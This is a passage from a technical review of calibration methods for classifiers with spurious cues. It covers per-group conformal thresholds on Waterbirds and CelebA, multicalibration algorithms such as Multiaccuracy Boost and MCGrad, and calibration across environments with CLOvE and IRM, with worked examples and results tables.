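Octadion and colleagues tested the rule on Waterbirds and CelebA with a target of 90%. They took image features from four networks: a ResNet-50 trained on the task itself, CLIP (trained to match images with captions), DINOv2 (trained on images without labels) and ViT-B/16 (trained on labelled photographs). They fitted a final layer to each set of features by ordinary training and by four methods meant to improve the worst group's accuracy. These included a last-layer version of Group DRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which fits the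 layer to data with equal numbers from each group. They resampled the images so that the cue agreed with the label 95% of the time in both the calibration and the test data.

The main score sums the classifier's probabilities from the most likely label down to the candidate label. The table gives worst-group coverage for ordinary training, followed by the difference between the best and worst training methods.

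| Dataset and network | Ordinary training, shared threshold | Ordinary training, per-group thresholds | Spread across methods, shared | Spread across methods, per-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 0.564 | 0.870 | 0.290 | 0.008 |
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 0.509 | 0.854 | 0.358 | 0.024 |
| Waterbirds, DINOv2 | 0.818 | 0.881 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 0.647 | 0.865 | 0.217 | 0.007 |
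| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 0.821 | 0.880 | 0.071 | 0.003 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 0.822 | 0.886 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| CelebA, DINOv2 | 0.813 | 0.885 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 0.804 | 0.886 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

The spreads exclude runs whose worst-group accuracy fell below a floor set in advance, among them ordinary training in the last two rows. Adding the dropped methods back raised the largest per-group spread only to 0.027.

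A short identity explains the failures under a shared threshold. Let π be the worst group's share of the calibration data, and let F_w and F_r be the coverage of the worst group and of the remaining cases. The shared threshold is set so that πF_w + (1 − π)F_r = 1 − α. Subtracting F_w from both sides gives

(1 − α) − F_w = (1 − π)(F_r − F_w).

The left side is the worst group's shortfall. For ordinary training with CLIP on Waterbirds, it is 0.900 − 0.509 = 0.391. The worst group, waterbirds on land, makes up 2.5% of the calibration data, so the formula implies that coverage is about 0.40 higher for the other images. The shortfall is at most (1 − π) times the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions, so a training method can reduce it by bringing those distributions closer together. With per-group thresholds, the coverage guarantee holds whatever the distributions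 are.

Coverage near the target thus follows from the method, as Octadion and colleagues acknowledge. Their contribution is to measure how badly a shared threshold can fail and how much that failure depends on training.

They also retrained the whole ResNet-50 on Waterbirds to check that the result did not depend on fixed features. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 0.516 to 0.738 and, with a shared threshold, worst-group coverage from 0.568 to 0.733. With per-group thresholds, worst-group coverage was 0.865 after ordinary training and 0.861 after Group DRO.

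*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* overstates in its title the advantage over DFR, the best of the robust methods. On Waterbirds, DFR with a shared threshold had worst-group coverage of 0.850 to 0.865, depending on the network, compared with 0.854 to 0.881 for ordinary training with per-group thresholds. Both approaches use group labels, but per-group thresholds don't change the classifier. The robust methods may also have been at a disadvantage. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, DFR had a worst-group accuracy of 0.812, against a published figure of 0.929, and last-layer Group DRO had 0.654, against 0.914 for the full version. Octadion and colleagues used a simpler training set-up and changed only the last layer in these runs.

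CelebA is weaker evidence about rare groups. Blond men are rare in the original data, but the resampling reversed the usual link between blond hair and gender. They made up 47.5% of the calibration data, and 7,095 draws of them came from only 140 photographs. They were still the worst group after ordinary training in the settings with ResNet-50 and CLIP features. The CelebA results therefore concern a group that was rare in training and common afterwards, and only Waterbirds provides evidence about a group that stays rare.

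Even with per-group thresholds, worst-group coverage stayed below the 0.90 target. Each group's coverage varies by chance around the target, and the lowest of four such values tends to fall about one standard deviation below it. In simulations of a procedure that meets the target exactly, with groups of the same sizes, the lowest coverage averaged 0.870 on Waterbirds and 0.885 on CelebA, compared with observed averages of 0.866 and 0.880. Thresholds for the smallest Waterbirds groups were noisy because each group had only 66 calibration images. A criterion set before the experiments required coverage within 0.02 of the target for every training method, along with a clear shortfall under the shared threshold. Only one of the eight combinations of dataset and network met it.

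### Changing proportions and missing group labels

Octadion and colleagues next kept the thresholds fixed and lowered the share of test images in which the cue agrees with the label from 95% to 50%. Worst-group coverage varied by at most 0.024 with per-group thresholds and by at most 0.037 with a shared one. Both results follow almost entirely from arithmetic, because changing the proportions leaves the images within each group the same, so a fixed threshold covers each group at the same rate as before.

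When groups have unequal coverage, changing their proportions changes overall coverage. On Waterbirds with CLIP, averaged over the training methods, a shared threshold covered the four groups at rates of 0.923, 0.857, 0.755 and 0.874. With the proportions used for calibration, these rates imply an overall coverage of about 0.89. With all four groups equally common, they imply 0.85, compared with 0.90 for per-group thresholds. The experiment did not test changes to the images within a group, such as new photographs showing different forests.

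The rule needs the background of a new image, though not its label. To remove that requirement, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the cue from the same features, then applied the rule with the predicted cue. In 30 of 34 combinations of dataset, network and training method, worst-group coverage stayed within 0.02 of its value with the true groups. The largest difference was 0.051, for ordinary training with CLIP on Waterbirds. When they used one minus the probability as the score, only 25 of the 34 stayed within 0.02.

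If the cue classifier gets the background wrong and puts a rare image into a common group, the image faces too strict a threshold and its set may lose the true label. The opposite mistake only makes the set larger. The classifier's average quality is therefore a poor guide to whether recalibration will work. On CelebA with CLIP features, the classifier scored 0.999 at separating the two cue values, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, yet one training method still missed the 0.02 limit.

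Predicting a background is harmless, but in CelebA the cue is gender. Octadion and colleagues advise against inferring an attribute like this if the result would be stored, disclosed or used in decisions about individuals. They would allow it if an operator already holds the attribute lawfully, or for an internal audit that doesn't affect decisions about individuals.

### The price in set size

The sets grew where the shared threshold had failed most. For ordinary training with CLIP on Waterbirds, the average set grew from 0.984 labels to 1.214, and the worst group's average grew from 1.080 to 1.278. An average below 1 means some sets are empty. Waterbirds has only two labels, so an average of 1.214 means at least 21% of sets contain both and cannot help anyone decide. Averaged over the training methods, sets grew with all four networks on Waterbirds and shrank with all four on CelebA.

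Robust training can partly offset this increase in set size. In five of the six settings where the comparison was possible, the best robust method gave the worst group smaller sets than ordinary training did. With CLIP on Waterbirds, the group's average set size was 1.155 instead of 1.278. The difference was only 0.003 in one of the five settings, and Octadion and colleagues call the pattern a tendency. They also acknowledge that two image datasets, each with two labels and two cue values, are a narrow basis for conclusions about set size.

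The main objection to per-group thresholds concerns how people use the prediction sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran preregistered trials with 600 participants on three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, and naming the emotion in a voice recording. Some participants worked without help, and others saw prediction sets with a target coverage of 90%. The groups were age bands for the photographs and gender for the other two tasks.

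On the photographs, per-group thresholds reduced the largest difference in coverage between age groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6, but increased the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 labels to 3.16. Groups that were harder to classify needed larger sets to reach the coverage target, and larger sets are less useful to someone who must choose one answer.

The researchers then measured how much the sets helped with each group by dividing the odds of a correct answer with sets by the odds without them. They compared groups by taking the ratio of the highest result to the lowest, so a ratio of 1 means equal benefit. Per-group thresholds raised this ratio from 1.26 to 1.51 on the photographs, from 1.12 to 1.33 on the biographies and from 1.01 to 1.28 on the recordings. For photographs of older people, participants who saw the per-group sets had 9% lower odds of answering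 correctly than those with no help, though this difference was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead of equal coverage. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) takes up that recommendation and examines a method that sets thresholds for clusters of similar labels, regardless of group, to reduce differences in set size.

These trials are good evidence about attribute groups whose coverage is moderately unequal, but weaker evidence about conflicting groups. In the CLIP experiment, a shared threshold left out the true label for about half of the waterbirds on land, a far larger shortfall than any in the trials. A short set that contains only the wrong label is of little use to a person, so per-group thresholds may well be better there. Octadion and colleagues recommend per-group thresholds where coverage itself is required, as in an audit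 or under a regulatory minimum, but warn that the size of the set affects the decision when a person acts on it.

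## Position three: calibrate over a large class of possible groups

Separate corrections for known groups don't fix a failing group that nobody listed. In the bird example, correcting for each background leaves predictions on the conflicting images as overconfident as before. The third position replaces the list of groups with an auditor class, a set of rules that each define a group from the input. The class might contain every combination of four recorded attributes, or every small decision tree over an image's features. An algorithm searches the class for groups whose predictions are wrong on average and corrects those predictions. Developers don't have to name the failing group in advance, but some rule in the class must identify it at least roughly.

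### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let f(x) be the predicted probability that an outcome y is 1, and let h be a rule that returns 1 for cases in its group and 0 for all others. A predictor is multiaccurate, with tolerance α, if

|E[h(x)(y − f(x))]| ≤ α, for every rule h in the auditor class.

It is multicalibrated if the errors also average to about zero at each predicted value:

|E[h(x)(y − f(x)) | f(x) = v]| ≤ α, for every rule h and every value v.

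Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed both requirements in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), with a stricter measure of error. They divide the error by the size of the group, or by the number of its members who share a predicted value, so that a small group gets the same protection as a large one. But they exclude groups below a minimum size and allow predictions to be wrong for a small share of each group.

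Multiaccuracy can hold even when predictions are badly wrong. Suppose everyone in a group has a true probability of one half, and a predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The average prediction is correct, but the predictor arbitrarily separates people who have the same true probability.

The same thing happens in the evenly split bird example. Suppose a rule could pick out exactly the 50 conflicting images, and let f(x) be the probability of "waterbird". The errors y − f(x) add up to 15.51 for the 25 waterbirds on land and −15.51 for the 25 landbirds on water. They cancel, so the classifier is perfectly multiaccurate on the conflicting group, even though it gets 64% of these images wrong. But it is not multicalibrated on this group, because 16 of the 25 conflicting images with a predicted probability of 0.07 show waterbirds, a frequency of 0.64.

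Multicalibration also depends on how fine the groups are. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group in which the outcome is certain for half the members and impossible for the other half. A predictor that predicts 0.5 for everyone is calibrated on the whole group. Once the class contains a rule that identifies the first half, exact multicalibration requires predicting 1 for those members and 0 for the others.

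### The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues

The algorithm can start from any predictor, or from a probability of one half for everyone. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into narrow score ranges and then repeats three steps:

1. Take a group from the class and, within it, the cases whose predictions fall in one score range.
2. Compare the average prediction for these cases with the observed frequency of the outcome.
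3. If they differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to every prediction in this slice.

Groups overlap, so a correction to forest photographs also changes some predictions for photographs taken at dusk, and may spoil an earlier correction there. The algorithm therefore has to recheck groups it has already corrected. Each correction lowers the squared error, as in the argument of Błasiok and colleagues. If the slice holds a share s of all cases and y − f(x) averages δ over it, adding δ to the predictions in the slice lowers the squared error over the whole population by sδ². Squared error cannot go below zero, so the number of corrections is limited.

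For example, a predictor that predicts one half for everyone has a squared error of 0.25. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, every group has at least 5% of the cases, and the algorithm ignores slices with less than 1% of their group. Each correction then lowers the error by at least 0.0005 × 0.01 = 0.000005, so there can be at most 50,000 corrections. The published proof allows for sampling error in the averages, which makes the limit larger.

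The finished predictor is a sequence of these corrections. For a new case, it goes through them in order and applies each shift only if the case belongs to that slice. It needs no group label or outcome, because every rule uses only the input and the current prediction.

The slices depend on predictions that the algorithm has already adjusted to the data, so checking them repeatedly on the same data can cause overfitting. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this with methods from differential privacy, which add noise to the results of the checks so that each individual case has little effect on them.

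### Searching without checking every group

With 100 yes-or-no attributes there are about 63 million combinations of four, and the basic algorithm may have to check each of them many times. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid these checks by turning the search into a learning problem. They give every case in a score range a label of (f(x) − y)/2, which is half its prediction error, and every other case a label of zero. A biased group in that range then corresponds to a rule that correlates with these labels.

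The program that solves this problem is called a weak agnostic learner. "Agnostic" means it works even if no rule in the class fits the labels well, and "weak" means it need not find the best one. If some rule's correlation with the labels is above a set level, the learner returns a function whose correlation exceeds a lower level. The function may lie outside the class, but shifting predictions by a small multiple of it still reduces the squared error.

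They also prove the converse, that any method that produces multicalibrated predictors for a class can serve as a weak agnostic learner for it. Computer scientists regard agnostic learning as hard in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time of any method must grow as some power of the number of groups for some classes.

In practice, developers search with ordinary regression or decision trees, which are not guaranteed to find a biased group whenever one exists. A stronger learner might therefore still find a fault in a predictor that passes. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives an efficient way to learn a multicalibrated predictor using a standard learning program, but shows that measuring the multicalibration error of a predictor someone else supplies can be computationally harder than learning a new one.

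### One correction on the 1,000 images

The classifier in the earlier example has a confidence of 0.93 on every image, and the outcome to predict is whether its answer is correct. Suppose the search finds an imperfect rule that flags 60 images, 40 conflicting and 20 agreeing. The rule might flag images with a webbed foot or a long bill in front of trees, and sometimes images where a branch resembles one.

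The classifier is right on 36% of the 40 conflicting images and 96% of the 20 agreeing ones, which gives an accuracy of (14.4 + 19.2)/60 = 0.56. The correction lowers the confidence of all 60 from 0.93 to 0.56. The other 940 images have an accuracy of 896.4/940, or about 0.954, so the correction raises their confidence to that value.

| Images | Number | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
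|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, conflicting | 40 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Flagged, agreeing | 20 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Not flagged, conflicting | 10 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.954 |
| Not flagged, agreeing | 930 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.954 |

The average confidence on the 50 conflicting images falls to 0.64, which reduces their overconfidence from 0.57 to 0.28. The squared error falls from 0.065 to 0.056. Sending every case with confidence below 0.9 to a human caught none of the 70 errors before. It now catches about 26 of them and requires a human to review 60 images.

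The predictor is now slightly more overconfident than before on the ten conflicting images the rule missed, and underconfident by 0.40 on the 20 agreeing images the rule wrongly flagged. But it is calibrated on the flagged images as a whole and on the unflagged images as a whole. To improve the predictor further, the algorithm would need another rule that separates conflicting from agreeing images within one of these sets.

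A rule is useful only if it flags conflicting images more often than chance would. Sixty images picked at random would include three conflicting ones on average, and accuracy on the sixty would be 0.93, so there would be nothing to correct. A more precise rule could correct the predicted labels as well as the confidence. If more than about 77% of the flagged images were conflicting, accuracy among them would fall below 0.5. The correction would then lower the predicted label's probability below 0.5, so the prediction would switch to the other label. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it never lowers that probability below 0.5.

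### Multiaccuracy Boost

The first well-known experiments with this approach used the weaker requirement. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) introduced Multiaccuracy Boost, a method for people who use a commercial classifier and cannot retrain it. The method needs only the classifier's outputs and a modest set of labelled examples.

In each round, a simple learner called the auditor is trained to predict the classifier's errors from the input. If its predictions correlate with the errors by more than a set amount, the method lowers the classifier's probabilities where they are too high and raises them where they are too low. The method runs the auditor on all the cases together, and also separately on those the original classifier gave a probability above one half and on the rest. The separate runs matter when there is a spurious cue. In the bird example, errors in the two directions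 cancel over the conflicting group as a whole, but not once the images are divided by predicted label.

Kim and colleagues trained a network on CelebA to classify faces as male or female, and it reached 98.4% accuracy on CelebA's test images. They applied their method using two other datasets: LFW+a, which has a demographic mix similar to CelebA's, and PPB, which is much smaller and roughly balanced by gender and skin colour. The auditor's inputs did not include race or gender. For comparison, the researchers retrained the network's last two layers on the same labelled examples. The table gives the percentage of faces that each version misclassified.

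| Test images | Original network | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retrained layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, everyone | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| LFW+a, men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| LFW+a, Black women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| PPB, everyone | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| PPB, men | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| PPB, dark-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

The method cut the error rate by more than half for Black women in LFW+a and for dark-skinned women in PPB, where it used only 855 labelled faces. Retraining worked better on PPB, but it requires access to the network, and it lost its advantage when the researchers used fewer labelled faces.

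Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee that the error rate in any group the auditor checks will rise to at most three times its old value plus a small allowance. They expected no increase in practice, but the error rate for men in LFW+a rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. This rise is compatible with the guarantee, which is loose for groups that start with few errors.

The result also depended on which representation of the images the auditor used. The original was a compressed description from a separate network, which had learned to reconstruct faces and so kept details such as skin colour. When the auditor used the classifier's own second-to-last layer instead, the error rate for dark-skinned women in PPB rose from 12.5% to 17.0%. Training a network to predict gender does little to preserve features that don't help with that prediction, so an auditor that relies on the network's internal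 features may miss the groups it fails on.

Kim and colleagues also looked at which faces the auditor scored as most and least affected by error. In the first round, the highest scores went to women and the lowest to men in suits, which led them to suspect that the classifier treated a suit as a sign of a man. In the second round, the highest scores went to dark-skinned women. They displayed only a handful of images, which is enough to hint at a spurious cue but not to establish one. The experiment measured classification errors, so it doesn't show how well the corrected probabilities matched observed frequencies.

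### MCGrad: naming features instead of groups

Tax and colleagues found that many engineers at Meta could not say which groups their models should protect. Their method, MCGrad, needs only a list of features. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

When boosting has reduced the loss as far as it can, the remaining errors satisfy

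E[h(x)(y − f(x))] = 0, for every tree h.

This is multiaccuracy for all groups that a tree can define. To get multicalibration, Tax and colleagues add the current prediction to the trees' inputs. A tree can then isolate a slice of a group by splitting on, say, age, country and whether the prediction lies between 0.8 and 0.9. But the correction changes the predictions, and the new ones may be wrong on slices that did not exist before. MCGrad therefore feeds them into another round of boosting and repeats this until the loss on validation data stops improving. If the first round doesn't reduce that loss, MCGrad keeps the original model.

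The trees can also overfit. Among the cases with the lowest predictions, a tree can often isolate a few that all happen to have negative outcomes and push their predicted probability towards zero. To prevent this, MCGrad requires the sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) in each leaf to exceed a minimum. A leaf with predictions near 0 or 1 therefore needs many more cases than one with predictions near one half.

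Tax and colleagues tested the method on 11 tabular datasets with 11,000 to 3.2 million records each, starting each time from a logistic regression. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, both over a large collection of automatically generated groups and over the short lists that Hansen and colleagues had used. The table gives the average reduction in this measure.

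| Method | Generated groups | Listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Jin and colleagues' small trees | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad had the best result on 10 of the 11 datasets for the generated groups and on five of the 11 for the listed groups. It was also much faster with many groups, taking about 20 microseconds per prediction with 1,000 groups, compared with 1,292 for Jin and colleagues' method and 5,019 for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

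Much of MCGrad's large advantage on the generated groups comes from having more information. It could use every feature, while the two other group methods received only membership in the listed groups. On a task of predicting employment, MCGrad reduced the measure from 87.3 to 7.2, and Jin and colleagues' method reduced it to 52.0. MCGrad reduced it only to 48.0 when restricted to the features that define the listed groups. On a second task, predicting residential mobility, MCGrad reduced the measure from 52.4 to 5.9 with all features and did not reduce it with the restricted ones. Boosted trees also have a lot of room to improve on a logistic regression, and average log loss fell by 10.4%. So the benchmark partly measures the benefit of replacing a weak model with a stronger one.

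The measure counts standard errors, so it is sensitive to dataset size. The value of 87.3 came from a dataset of 3.2 million records and corresponds to an absolute miscalibration of only about 0.027, which MCGrad reduced to 0.002.

Meta's production figures come from two internal systems. On one, the company ran A/B tests, which divide live traffic at random between two versions of a model. The tests compared 27 models that already used Platt scaling with versions with MCGrad, and the new version was significantly better on the chosen performance measure for 24 of them. On the other system, MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of more than 120 models and ECE for 86.0%, with a median reduction in ECE of 54%. That comparison used the existing models as the baseline, without adding ordinary recalibration.

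This is strong evidence that the method is practical and usually improves a model, but neither the benchmarks nor the production comparisons tested a broken cue by singling out cases in which a feature pointed to the wrong label. The 86.0% figure is for ECE over all cases, an average that can hide a failing group, and the A/B tests measured overall performance. Tax and colleagues did not try images or text, where most of the known examples of spurious cues occur, and they warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse if the data change after fitting. They investigated some of the models whose results had worsened and found that, in several cases, engineers had drawn the training and test data from clearly different populations.

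### Guarantees for boosted trees

The original theory of multicalibration did not cover MCGrad, because MCGrad never sorts predictions into score ranges while it runs. Some of MCGrad's designers later proved that its predictions are calibrated on average over a randomly chosen rule from the class. Such an average can hide one badly miscalibrated group among many well-calibrated ones, just as average calibration does.

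Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) closed this gap in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* with a guarantee for the worst rule in the class. Boosting leads to multiaccuracy if a tree can add a multiple of any rule to the current prediction. It leads to multicalibration if the tree can also confine that change to a chosen interval of predictions and the final predictions are rounded to a limited set of values.

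The rounding is necessary because the definition of calibration is sensitive to tiny differences between predictions. Suppose half of all cases have a true probability of 0.85 and receive a prediction of 0.4501, while the rest have a true probability of 0.05 and receive 0.4499. If the trees cannot separate the two kinds of case using the input, and treat all predictions between 0.4 and 0.5 alike, no correction they can make lowers the loss. Yet the error is about 0.4 at each exact predicted value. Rounding both predictions to 0.45 makes them calibrated, since 45% of all these cases have the outcome, but distinguishing the two kinds of case would still require a richer set of rules.

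Boosting can cover a richer class of groups than the auditor's individual rules describe. Ye and Li (2026) prove in *Multicalibration Boosting* that, with unlimited data and rounds, boosting removes errors that correlate with any sum of the auditor's rules or with anything such sums can approximate. This adds nothing for a fixed list of groups but a great deal for small decision trees, because sums of many small trees can describe groups that no single one could. An auditor made of simple rules may therefore find a complicated failing group after enough rounds.

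Their version of the algorithm also protects small groups better. It stops when the weighted error of the worst rule, divided by that rule's typical size, falls below the tolerance α. For a group that makes up a fraction π of the cases, this limits the average error to α/√π. Applying the same tolerance to the undivided error limits it to α/π. With a tolerance of 0.02 and a group that makes up 5% of the cases, the limits are 0.09 and 0.40.

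Ye and Li's simulations are also relevant to the first position. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, often predicted a numerical outcome more accurately than a linear regression but had larger average errors in groups defined by gender and ethnicity. The linear regression had an advantage because its inputs included group indicators, and least squares makes the training errors sum to zero in any group with an indicator. When the researchers removed the indicators, the linear regression's group errors grew. Good overall accuracy did not ensure small average errors in every group, even in a simple setting with no spurious cue.

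They also found that too many rounds of correction can harm accuracy. With limited data, later rounds increasingly fit noise, and Ye and Li recommend stopping early, as MCGrad does. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that one can multicalibrate any predictor on a class while increasing its squared error by no more than a small multiple of the tolerance, but their theorem assumes enough data to estimate each correction well.

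All of these methods need labelled cases to compute the errors, and labels are often scarce. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* offers a partial way round this. Suppose a moderation team has a set of confirmed toxic comments and a large pile of comments that nobody has reviewed. Let g(x) be 1 for comments in a given group and score range and 0 otherwise, and let π₊ be the share of all comments that are toxic. Then

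E[g(x)(y − f(x))] = π₊ E[g(x) | toxic] − E[g(x) f(x)].

The team can estimate the first average from the confirmed comments and the second from the unreviewed ones, so it can check and correct a group without any comments labelled "not toxic". But it needs to know π₊, and the confirmed comments must be a random sample of all toxic ones. If moderators mostly confirm the kinds of comments the classifier already recognises, the estimate will miss errors on the rest.

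## Position four: calibrate across environments so that the spurious cue is dropped

A classifier can be calibrated in every group definable from the input and still rely on a spurious cue, because the cue is real evidence as long as its link to the label holds. The fourth position is therefore to compare calibration across several environments, such as hospitals, where that link differs. If the same score corresponds to different label frequencies in different environments, this suggests that the classifier relies on something unstable.

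### One score in two hospitals

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that predicts illness in two hospitals. Among patients with a score of 0.9, 85% are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other. If each hospital has equally many such patients, 90% of them are ill in the pooled data, so the classifier looks calibrated there. A single recalibration curve cannot correct this, because it gives these patients the same new score in both hospitals.

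The same comparison exposes the fault in the bird classifier. It has a confidence of 0.93 on every image and is right on 96% of agreeing images and 36% of conflicting ones. Suppose a second collection of photographs has 20% conflicting images instead of 5%. Accuracy there is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84, but confidence is still 0.93. If π₁ and π₂ are the shares of conflicting images in the two collections, and a₁ and a₀ are the accuracies on agreeing and conflicting images, then

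difference in accuracy between the collections = (π₂ − π₁)(a₁ − a₀) = 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09.

A classifier that assigns the same confidence to every image can be calibrated in both collections only if a₁ = a₀. Conflicting images would then no longer be a failing group.

Wald and colleagues call a classifier f invariant if each score corresponds to the same frequency in every environment:

E[Y | f(X) = α, environment e] = E[Y | f(X) = α, environment e′], for every score α that occurs in both.

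According to their lemma, a classifier that is calibrated in every training environment is invariant across them. Conversely, a single recalibration curve can calibrate an invariant classifier in all of these environments without raising its squared error in any. An invariant classifier may be overconfident, but in the same way in each environment, so ordinary recalibration can correct it.

A classifier can be calibrated in every environment without being useful. If half the birds in each collection are waterbirds, a constant prediction of 0.5 is calibrated in all of them, so developers also have to require accuracy.

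A difference between hospitals also doesn't prove that the classifier uses a spurious cue. Suppose a positive result on a sound test is nine times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. If half the patients are ill, a positive result means a 90% chance of illness. If 40% are ill in one hospital and 60% in another, the chance is 86% in the first and 93% in the second, which is almost the pattern in the example. Wald and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that there are no hidden variables and that the hospital has no direct effect on the label. Under these assumptions, smoking may be more common among one hospital's patients, but its effect on lung cancer must be the same everywhere. Spurious features, such as the marks that technicians leave on X-rays, may have a different link to cancer in each hospital.

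### More than twice as many environments as spurious features

For a simple class of models, Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated across enough environments must drop the cue. In these models, the label is positive with the same probability in every environment, and all features are normally distributed given the label. These distributions are the same in every environment for the stable features, but for the d spurious features their mean and covariance depend on the environment. The classifier is linear, meaning that it computes its probability from a weighted sum of the features. If it is calibrated in more than 2d training environments in general position, its weights on all the spurious features are zero. "General position" excludes coincidences between the environments' parameters that have probability zero if those parameters vary freely.

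The proof starts from the weighted sum, s. In environment i, s is centred on mᵢ for positive cases and −mᵢ for negative ones, with variance vᵢ in both. The log-odds of a positive label given s are then 2mᵢs/vᵢ plus a constant. A score can mean the same thing everywhere only if mᵢ/vᵢ is the same in every environment. Let u be the vector of weights on the spurious features, and let μᵢ and Σᵢ be those features' mean and covariance in environment i. After rescaling all the weights so that the shared ratio is 1, the condition becomes

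uᵀΣᵢu − μᵢᵀu = c, for every environment i,

where c depends only on the stable features. Setting u to zero makes the left side equal in all environments. Any other u has to produce the same number from k different means and covariances.

Each environment adds one equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and c. This suggests that d + 2 environments would usually be enough, and Wald and colleagues prove it when the spurious features are uncorrelated and equally noisy within each environment. For the general case, they write the left side as (Σᵢu − μᵢ)ᵀu and let the two copies of u vary separately, which gives 2d + 1 unknowns. The equations still hold if the second copy and c are multiplied by the same number, so only 2d of the unknowns matter, and more than 2d equations rule out every solution except u = 0.

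One spurious feature thus requires three environments, and 100 features require 201. The version of Camelyon17 that Wald and colleagues used has four training hospitals, enough for one spurious feature. The theorem also assumes exact calibration and unlimited data. Wald and colleagues describe it as a motivation for their methods, not a full justification.

### Three methods and the Colored MNIST test

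Wald and colleagues proposed three ways to apply the idea. The simplest is model selection: among trained models whose validation accuracy exceeds a threshold, choose the one with the lowest average ECE across the training environments. Another is robust isotonic regression, which chooses the isotonic curve z with the smallest squared error in the worst environment:

minimise over z the largest value, over environments e, of (1/Nₑ) Σᵢ (z(fₑ,ᵢ) − yₑ,ᵢ)²,

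where Nₑ is the number of validation cases from environment e, and fₑ,ᵢ and yₑ,ᵢ are the score and label of case i.

The third method, CLOvE, adds a calibration penalty to the training loss. For each environment with m cases, the penalty is

(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − pᵢ)(cⱼ − pⱼ) K(pᵢ, pⱼ),

where pᵢ is the confidence on case i, cᵢ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, and K is larger for cases with similar confidence. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within an environment, but the penalties are added across environments, so errors in different hospitals cannot cancel.

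Colored MNIST is the standard test for such methods. The task is to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the usual version, the designers deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that the colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in another and 90% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour is therefore right 85% of the time on average in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. One that uses only shape can reach 75% in both.

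Wald and colleagues trained 100 networks with each of three methods and then chose among them. The network with the best validation accuracy scored 85.43% in the training environments but 10.96% in the test environment. Selecting by ECE produced a network with 64.98% test accuracy, but only when the accuracy threshold was below 75%. Above that, test accuracy fell sharply. The threshold is hard to choose because developers would not normally know that 75% is the most a shape-only classifier can achieve.

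One of the three training methods was invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which seeks features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. Its practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's raw scores by a number w and penalises the slope of each environment's loss at w = 1. With negative log-likelihood as the loss, the slope is zero exactly when the best temperature for that environment is 1. The penalty therefore constrains only one number per environment, while calibration has to hold at every score. In a simplified problem with two yes-or-no features, Wald and colleagues show that IRMv1 can favour a classifier that uses colour. Their own penalty is zero only for the right classifier and a constant one.

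Across the Colored MNIST networks, average ECE in the training environments correlated with test accuracy at −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. But CLOvE was not always the better training method. In the usual version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 produced more networks that nearly ignored colour than CLOvE did. When shape agreed with the label 95% of the time, the networks' mistakes in reading digits made it hard for CLOvE to find the exact solution.

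### Results on WILDS

Wald and colleagues also tested their methods on WILDS. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models that began with ordinary training. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of land use. "Pooled isotonic" means one curve fitted to all environments together.

| Dataset and measure | Original | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, worst region | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
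| Camelyon17, new hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Civil Comments, average over groups | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

FMoW gives the clearest support for the fourth position, because the pooled curve brought almost no improvement there. On Civil Comments, the pooled curve accounted for 13 of the 17 points gained, so most of the improvement did not depend on separating the environments. On Camelyon17, the pooled curve did as well as the robust curve, and the original model's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four runs.

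Wald and colleagues also used CLOvE to train new top layers on the validation data, but their comparison doesn't include a version with the same extra training and no penalty. Some of the gain may therefore come from the additional data. The table reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 were right 90% of the time in the new hospital.

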